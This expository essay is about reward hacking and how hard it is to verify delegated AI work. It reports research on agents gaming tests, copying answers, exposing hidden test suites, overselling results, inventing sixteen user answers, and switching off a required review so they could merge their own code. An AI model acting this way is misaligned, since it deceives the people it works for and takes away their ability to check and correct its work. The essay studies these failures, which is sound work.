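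That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for a true value of 1.5 and a proxy score of 0.5. Another never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, so its true value and proxy score are both 0.9. The second policy has the higher proxy score, even though the owner prefers the first.

The main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every slight variation of it), an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two rewards increase in even slightly different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Considering only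 policies that score nearly the best on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

The theorem shows that a harmful trade exists, but not that training will find it or how much harm it would do. The definition treats a proxy as hackable whether it misranks two almost equally good policies or permits a disaster. It also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which is seldom a worry. As Skalse and colleagues point out, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They also prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the number of available policies is finite, as when the robot cannot randomise, and the policies differ in what they do. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that a simplified score is automatically safe, but it does not estimate the risk in a particular job.

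### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart into four forms:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score partly chooses lucky noise.
- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal over the usual range and stops following it at extreme values.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal.
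- Adversarial: an agent manipulates the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates two of these with answer length. In the extremal case, longer answers may be better up to a point, after which extra length adds nothing. In the causal case, informative answers may happen to be long, so padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.

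The regressional form of Goodhart's law is the mildest. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean reflects real quality. True quality therefore still rises with the score, but more slowly. If harder optimisation makes the work worse, there must be another cause.

### What selection does without any cheating

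A check can let through mostly bad work even if the agent is entirely honest. Suppose it passes all good work and 5% of bad work, and 10% of attempts are good. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are good and pass, and 45 of the 900 bad ones also pass. So 100 of the 145 passes, or 69%, are genuine. On a harder task, where 1% of attempts are good, 10 good attempts and about 50 bad ones pass, and only 17% of the passes are genuine. In general, if a share $g$ of attempts is good and the check passes a share $f$ of bad attempts,

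$$\text{genuine share of passes}=\frac{g}{g+f(1-g)}.$$

The check is equally accurate in both cases. The harder task simply gives it more bad work to miss.

Retrying until something passes doesn't raise the share of passes that are genuine. If the attempts are independent, the chances of a genuine pass and of a false pass stay the same from one attempt to the next, so the first pass on the harder task is still genuine only 17% of the time. Getting that pass takes about 17 attempts on average.

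Retrying can even make things worse for a principal with a mix of tasks. Suppose half its tasks are of the easier kind and half are of the harder kind. If the agent attempts each task once, 54% of the passes are genuine, because few of the harder tasks pass at all. If the agent retries every task until it passes, half of the accepted work comes from the harder tasks, and the genuine share falls to 43%.

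A stricter check helps. If it passed only 0.5% of bad work, 67% of the passes on the harder task would be genuine. But this calculation assumes the false-pass rate is fixed, when it also depends on the agent. If training teaches the agent what passes the check, and the false-pass rate rises from 5% to 20%, the share of genuine passes on the easier task falls from 69% to 36%.

### Optimising against a learned judge

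Gao and colleagues measured what happens when optimisation goes too far. They studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* is trained to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They could then optimise against a proxy and check how the gold model scored the result.

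They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved the distribution of answers from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

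The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for instance, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level at $d=4$, which corresponds to about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction up to $n=60{,}000$.

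Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect the adversarial form, because their GPT-3-family models were too weak to manipulate a judge. They warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

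Later experiments support the curve's rise and fall more strongly than its exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's choices as the standard of quality. The reinforcement-learning formula again fitted the results, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them with a similar error.

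Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They modelled the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and proved that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

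Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, and more data raises it only slowly. If $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and covered the same range of comparisons. The best true score achieved with each amount of data closely followed the square root of the logarithm of $M$. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The data clearly rule out a score that grows in proportion to $M$ or to its square root, so a developer can't expect collecting more comparisons alone to make up for a flawed judge. The gold standard was a model, though, and a real person brings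 additional weaknesses.

### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about a long passage, arguing for each answer, and to write short programs. For the questions, they trained models against two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general user preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check code with a few simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

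After the models were trained, the evaluators approved more of their work, but it was hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. With the general reward model, it rose from 47% to 70%. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness, its work improved and its errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

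Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

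Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the truncation but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the true score no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found that around a third of the problem descriptions had been truncated in its training.

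The human judgements still show that people accepted more wrong work from these trained models, but ordinary RLHF may not produce such models. Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, which no longer seems accurate for the question-answering task. The experiment is better evidence about the narrower case where the judge cannot see the facts that decide whether the work is right. A manager who reads only an agent's report is in a similar position. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

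### Drift or pursuit

An agent could learn to reward hack in two ways. Training might reinforce particular habits, such as writing programs that recognise test inputs, or it might teach the agent to work out what the check rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. When the check changes, an agent with a narrow habit keeps the habit, whereas a reward-seeking agent adapts to whatever it believes will score well. A reward-seeking agent may therefore be honest in a test of honesty only because it believes honesty will score well.

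The results of Khalifa and colleagues mostly fit the simpler explanation. They trained eight models on the arithmetic game with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. These solutions had all passed the test, but 1.2% had done so by cheating. After that, several of the models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one cheated in 96% of its final attempts, nearly always by overriding the test. Another, Llama 3.1-8B, still hardly cheated. A small number of false passes in the training data had given some models a habit of cheating, which the reward then strengthened. But the habit also spread to other programming tasks.

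Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested directly for reward-seeking. Watching a model can't reveal it, because a model that follows the grader acts like one that follows the user whenever the same behavior satisfies both. So the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents stating, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. In this example, the model is following the grader if the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second.

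The documents had to contrast the two preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned only what one authority wanted tended to assume the others wanted the same. Following the grader could then have been an attempt to please the user.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capability and included no safety training, so these were not the version of o3 that the public used. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so better memory of the documents is unlikely to explain the trend. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

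They also tested a conflict with more at stake. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and could then complete the task only by breaking the promise. When a late-stage model had read documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, the rate was 9%. For an early-stage model, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late-stage model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the drop to 9% came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

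Redwood Research had trained two further models to pass coding tests by changing the test files. On a simple choice of coding style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version trained to hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention changing tests, so at least the gpt-oss-120b model seems to have learned something broader than a particular exploit.

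This is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, though it comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. The method may also be biased towards the grader, since it slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations when Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please users. The changes over training are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute levels. Newer models show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

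### Wider misbehaviour, and permission to hack

Learning to cheat on tests may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Rogero, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that learning to reward hack drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A principal who tested the model by chatting with it could therefore have missed the problem.

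One counterintuitive remedy is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*, and Rogero describes it as more successful than the training on human feedback. The model may still hack, and the reward still reinforces the hacking. But because the model has been told it may hack, training doesn't also reinforce defiance of the developer's wishes. Developers can also see where their checks are weak. Rogero adds that nobody fully understands why the method works, and that its developers recommend it as one safeguard among several.

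Other work has found limits. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can leave the wider misbehaviour hidden until particular features appear in the context. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to get a similar benefit by training a Llama model on synthetic documents. On average, the trained model spoke more favourably of reward hacking than an ordinary model whose instructions said that hacking was fine. This did not protect it from the wider misbehaviour, so changing what a model says about cheating is evidently not enough to change what it learns from being rewarded for it.

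## What passing the tests shows about delegated software

Software is the best place to measure the verification gap because programmers already use both a quick check and a more faithful one. A test suite runs in minutes and is easy to repeat. Review by a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for a project's code, takes a skilled person's time, but it also covers whether a change fits the rest of the program and whether other people can read and alter it. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so their standards are close to what a real principal wants. Researchers can apply both checks to the same work and count how often maintainers reject code that passed the tests.

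Several of these comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent receives a real report of a bug or missing feature that somebody later fixed, along with the code from before the fix. The agent returns a change to the code, which passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human fix and doesn't break the tests for the rest of the program. The agent never sees these tests, so in principle it can't tailor its work to them.

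### Passing work that maintainers would reject

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main adds it to the project's official code.) Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, but not who had written each one. It also asked them to overlook any missing tests, which favoured the agents.

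Reviewers disagree, so some rejections reflect only taste. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, though on average they rated these fixes as 90% of the way to an acceptable change. METR then divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a score of 100% would mean that maintainers accepted the agents' fixes as often as the human ones.

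On that scale, the agents' merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below their test score, with a standard error of 2.7. A principal can roughly estimate from METR's counts how much of the passing work would be merged. The five models made about 475 attempts, of which 265, or 56%, passed the tests. The maintainers would have merged about 21% of all the attempts, or 37 of every 100 that passed. Dividing 37 by 68 to allow for strict reviewers gives about 55%, which still leaves nearly half of the passing work rejected.

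The allowance is debatable because it treats every rejection of a human fix as noise, when some of those fixes may have had real faults or fallen behind the project's current standards. In that case, the unadjusted figure of 37 in 100 is closer to what a principal should expect. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The agents still scored only about half of what they scored on the tests, so minor style problems can't explain most of the gap.

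METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, some broke unrelated code, and some didn't properly fix the reported problem. The tests don't measure code quality, so the first group is an example of the neglect of unmeasured work described earlier. The other two are more worrying because the tests were supposed to check for those failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more changes from it that passed the tests and still failed at the core of the task.

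Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, so this isn't a comparison of agents with people. METR thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models can't produce mergeable work. The finding applies to a principal who accepts the first version that passes the tests.

The sample is also narrow, covering three projects and one way of running the agents. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated tools on such old code, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but METR calls this weak evidence. That estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available when released.

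A gap this large can greatly change an estimate of what an agent can do. METR also calculated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These figures depend on extrapolation, because most SWE-bench tasks take a similar amount of time, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

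The human fixes in this study changed only about 17 lines of code on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 larger tasks, where the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. One agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the changes that METR reviewed could be merged as submitted. METR's own staff did the reviewing, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a larger change has more room for untested faults.

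### Writing the maintainer's standards down

Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a repeatable check. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) recruited more than twenty open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task writing the task and its grading criteria. Some criteria are mechanical. One limits which files the agent may change. Another requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. A language model grades softer qualities such as readability.

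In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. The printed result was identical, so a test that checked only the output would pass. But if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place, and the rest will still go to the error output. Under the maintainer's criteria, this was a reason to refuse the change.

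Newer models have not closed this gap on hard tasks. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The scores are weighted, with zero for any change that fails an essential requirement, and Cognition chose difficult tasks, so they aren't merge rates for ordinary work. Cognition also has a product to sell. Still, the results make it less likely that METR found a gap only because it tested old models.

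A maintainer's approval is better evidence of sound code than a passing test, but it is still a proxy. While preparing the new tasks, Cognition often found subtle problems in fixes that projects had already merged, and one of its auditing agents found a security vulnerability that human reviewers had let through.

### Sound work that the tests reject

Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers, at least six per task, found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. The flaws remained after an earlier clean-up, in which three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to select the benchmark's 500.

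In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a fix for three, and models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

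OpenAI audited only tasks that a capable model kept failing, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks among the benchmark's 500, so at least 16% are flawed. When a strong model's score approaches the top, many of its remaining failures may result from flawed tests.

It also bears on METR's result, which assumes that maintainers would reject anything the tests rejected. METR's own small check supported this assumption, since the tests wrongly rejected a valid change on only one of 27 tasks, but METR hadn't chosen those tasks at random. If tests wrongly fail more work than METR assumed, the 24-point gap between the two scores is an overestimate. The share of *passing* changes that maintainers would reject doesn't depend on the assumption.

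Models passed some tests from memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for at least some tasks, presumably because those tasks were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a setting, `edit_only`, that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1. The resulting code may have been good, but it was poor evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody had fixed before.

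OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. The agents' labels overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about tests that covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. AI auditors may find it harder to notice a missing test than a badly written one.

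When a test wrongly fails good work, the principal mostly loses time, because someone has to investigate or redo the work. An agent that keeps revising its code may also fit it to whatever odd detail the test requires.

### Passing by finding the answer

The results so far could have occurred without any agent aiming at the check. Evidence that agents do aim at it comes from records of how they passed. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read the full records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without knowing which had passed, and classified whether the agent had worked out the fix or retrieved it. It judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

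The tasks came from public projects, so an agent could look up the answers. In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the finished fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug report. In a few cases, the agent went further. One agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its program.

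Cursor then removed the project history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The 63% figure implies that retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original Opus score, but the restrictions lowered it by only 14. The agent apparently looked up answers even though it could have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without them. This estimate is rough, since the restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the web, and the model may still have remembered some fixes from training.

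Whether retrieval counts as reward hacking depends on what the principal wants. A principal who wants a bug fixed would usually be glad if the agent found an existing fix, which a human programmer would also look for, but one who wants to know how well the agent solves new problems learns little from a copied answer. Cursor's auditor classified only where the fix came from and did not assess whether the agent knew it was defeating the purpose of the test. Jain does not report how often human readers agreed with the auditor, and notes that the rates depend on the instructions. Agents attempted more hacks when told to keep working without stopping. The lower scores under restricted access are independent evidence that retrieval raised scores, though they can't confirm the 63% figure.

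Copied fixes at least tend to work, but agents can also pass tests in less benign ways. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of one model's attempts at GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make existing software faster without breaking it, were reward hacks that the correctness tests didn't catch. To supplement the tests, they added an AI detector that judges each change against written criteria.

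Hiding the tests helps only if the agent can't uncover them. Rogero describes a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite.

### Overstated success in real sessions

Benchmarks are artificial, and agents may behave differently when they do real work for people. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of people's sessions with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff.

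Transluce looked for two behaviours. *Overselling* means the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate account. *Monitor evasion* means the agent weakened or skipped a check on its own work without the user's permission, even if it did so openly. A case was *severe* if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

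| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Of which severe | Transluce's own sessions | Of which severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

(The severe rates are shares of all the sessions.)

Much of the overselling was minor. After repairing a website's menu, one agent listed the new link under "Verified working", although it couldn't log in to see the page. It had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check at a glance. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions about a plan, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned nothing. The agent made up all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

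Severe monitor evasion could be just as plain. One project required an approving review before any change could enter its main code. An agent switched off that requirement, merged its own change and switched it back on. The agent told the user only that the automated checks had passed and that it was merging.

Transluce counts a case as overselling if the user would be misled, so the 34.7% includes careless summaries as well as deception. A case still counts if it is later corrected. For severe cases, Transluce told its AI judge to excuse honest mistakes, but the judge could still count a fabricated result as flagrant without any evidence of what the agent believed, as with the sixteen answers. Sometimes the agent's written reasoning revealed a motive. Agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic", especially when they thought the change was small.

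Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. Transluce refined the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, compared its verdicts with human labels on a small set, and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe verdict. These arguments should have removed many false alarms among the severe cases, but Transluce doesn't report how often the final judge agreed with people. The judge was also likely to miss some cases, because Transluce found lies by omission hard to detect. Detecting them required checking the whole session for something the agent had failed to do.

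The rates shouldn't be applied to every user. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from one person, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules, and without those cases the rate would be about 1%. But many sessions had no check to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than the rate in the table. The large difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions has no clear explanation, because the users, tasks and models all differed.

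### What a green test report supports

How much a principal can conclude from a passed test depends first on who ran it. If the agent ran the tests and the principal has seen only its summary, the principal is relying on the agent's word, which Transluce's results show is often too generous. The principal can catch an invented pass by reading the output of the test run, but that won't reveal whether the agent deleted a failing test or loosened its requirements. To catch those changes, the principal has to run its own copy of the tests on the finished code, in an environment the agent couldn't alter.

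A pass under those conditions is good evidence against an honest mistake in the behaviour the tests check. It is also some evidence that older features still work, as far as the older tests cover them. It is much weaker evidence about untested cases, and METR's maintainers found basic faults even in short changes that had passed.

Loopholes are harder to rule out, because the program does pass. If the agent could have found the tests or the answer, passing doesn't show that the agent could solve a new problem. For a principal who only wants this bug fixed, a copied solution may be fine, but a program that only returns stored test answers is useless. The principal can distinguish the two by running the program on inputs the agent has never had access to.

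Passing the tests is almost no evidence that the code is readable, is well designed or fits the rest of the project. More tests of behaviour won't change that, as the example of the split warning shows, so someone has to read the code or write down criteria like Cognition's.

In METR's sample, a maintainer would have merged a little over 20% of all the agents' changes and about 37% of those that passed the tests. For changes that failed, METR's small check suggests the figure is only a few percent. Tests of this kind are therefore better at ruling out bad work than at identifying work to accept. When capable agents keep failing the same test, however, the failure needs a second look, because the test itself is a likely cause.

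## Whether checking is easier than doing

The maintainers who turned down passing code could judge it partly because they write such code themselves. But a principal often delegates a task because it can't do the work. It then relies on the stronger claim that people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Everyday experience supports this claim only in part. A dental patient can tell that a tooth has stopped hurting, but not whether the filling will last ten years.

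### What a finished sudoku proves

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, has a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than doing. To check a finished sudoku, a person confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are unchanged. That takes a few minutes and no skill at solving puzzles. There are $9^{50}$ ways to fill 50 blank cells, or about $5\times10^{47}$. Good methods still solve ordinary puzzles quickly, so the gap between checking and solving only becomes large on bigger grids. The work of checking grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, while the time known methods need to solve the hardest puzzles grows far faster.

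*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Does this grid puzzle have a solution?" is in NP, and the completed grid is the certificate. Computer scientists widely believe that some questions in NP cannot be answered quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. A principal who could never solve such a puzzle can still check a solution and accept it, even from a dishonest agent, because the check covers everything the principal asked for.

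But a finished grid doesn't prove that the puzzle has only one solution. To prove that, someone has to rule out every other grid. Important claims about software have the same form. The claim that no input makes a program reveal a password could still be false after a million harmless inputs, because a single bad input is enough to disprove it.

P ≠ NP is about the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't imply that a particular task of ordinary size is easier to check than to do. Adding up a column of figures, for example, takes about as long to check as to do. The theory also applies only to exactly stated questions, not to questions such as whether an essay is persuasive or a kitchen is pleasant to cook in.

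### Rice's theorem

No general checker can answer every exact question about programs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it correctly sorts lists. If one could, we could use it to tell whether any program $P$ stops on any input $x$. We would write a new program that runs $P$ on $x$, discards the result, and then sorts its list with a reliable routine. The new program sorts correctly if $P$ stops on $x$, and otherwise never reaches the sorting routine. The checker's answer would therefore tell us whether $P$ stops on $x$, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input.

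This result rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A checker can still give the right answer for some programs and "don't know" for the rest, and a principal can refuse any program that gets a "don't know". An agent can also deliver a program with a proof that it works. Checking a given proof is mechanical and always finishes, whereas searching for one may go on forever.

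A programmer who writes correct code normally has a reason to think it works, so the programs people want are rarely impossible to prove correct. If an agent can't find a proof for one version of a program, it can write a simpler version.

### Buyers who don't know what to look for

Researchers in AI *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, have debated how far beyond puzzles and proofs checking remains easier than doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people could not verify an advanced AI system's contributions to alignment research. Paul Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

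Christiano gave little argument for the claim that checking is easier than doing. The best example in its favor comes from a commenter on a later post, who can tell that a chair is comfortable, a bottle holds water and a pepper grinder works without being able to make any of them.

The later post, John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), uses household goods to argue the opposite. Wentworth expects that investigating almost any object in the house thoroughly would reveal a flaw that makes life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers don't know to look for the flaw, so the manufacturer gains nothing by fixing it. When commenters defended chairs, Wentworth described getting a sore neck at a desk. The screen is in a bad position, but people adjust to it without noticing, and by the time their neck hurts, the cause is no longer obvious.

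Wentworth and Christiano had also argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow some of the room's air outdoors, so warm air leaks in to replace it. But a buyer standing in front of the machine feels only the cold draught.

Christiano and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. Christiano asks whether checking is easier than doing, while Wentworth asks whether checking is good enough. As another commenter pointed out, hidden flaws in a refrigerator don't count against Christiano's claim unless building a better one would be easier than noticing them. A chair that gives its owner a sore neck is probably still much better than one the owner would have made. Delegating can therefore be better than doing the work yourself and still leave a large gap between what you want and what you can check. Some commenters also thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view.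 One said Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

The main question is how much the hard-to-check properties matter. Wentworth's argument about AI risk requires only one property that people can't check and can't survive without, and Wentworth suggests the absence of strategic deception as a candidate. Wentworth also argues that principals can easily get whatever they can easily check, so the remaining properties become the bottleneck. This is consistent with agents shifting effort towards the qualities they are rewarded for, and with human raters accepting more wrong answers after training made those answers more persuasive.

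The commenters also disagreed about what complexity theory implies. One argued that most real problems lie outside NP, because nobody could write a procedure to test whether a particular fridge best serves a buyer's long-term values. Another answered that the difficulty has little to do with computing power. Choosing the best fridge would be easy if someone could write a function that scored fridges, but nobody has stated the problem as a computation. The second commenter seems right that the buyer lacks a specification rather than computing power.

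Doing can even be easier than checking. A programmer can keep to familiar techniques, but a reviewer has to follow whatever techniques the programmer chose. Qwen's developers claim that checking code, usually easier than writing it, is becoming the harder task.

### Mathematics and the formal statement

Mathematics should be the best case for Christiano's claim that checking is easier than doing. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used.

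About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no such code. This is only weak evidence that the code helped, since a single error occurring at random would have had a 55% chance of being in a manuscript without Lean code.

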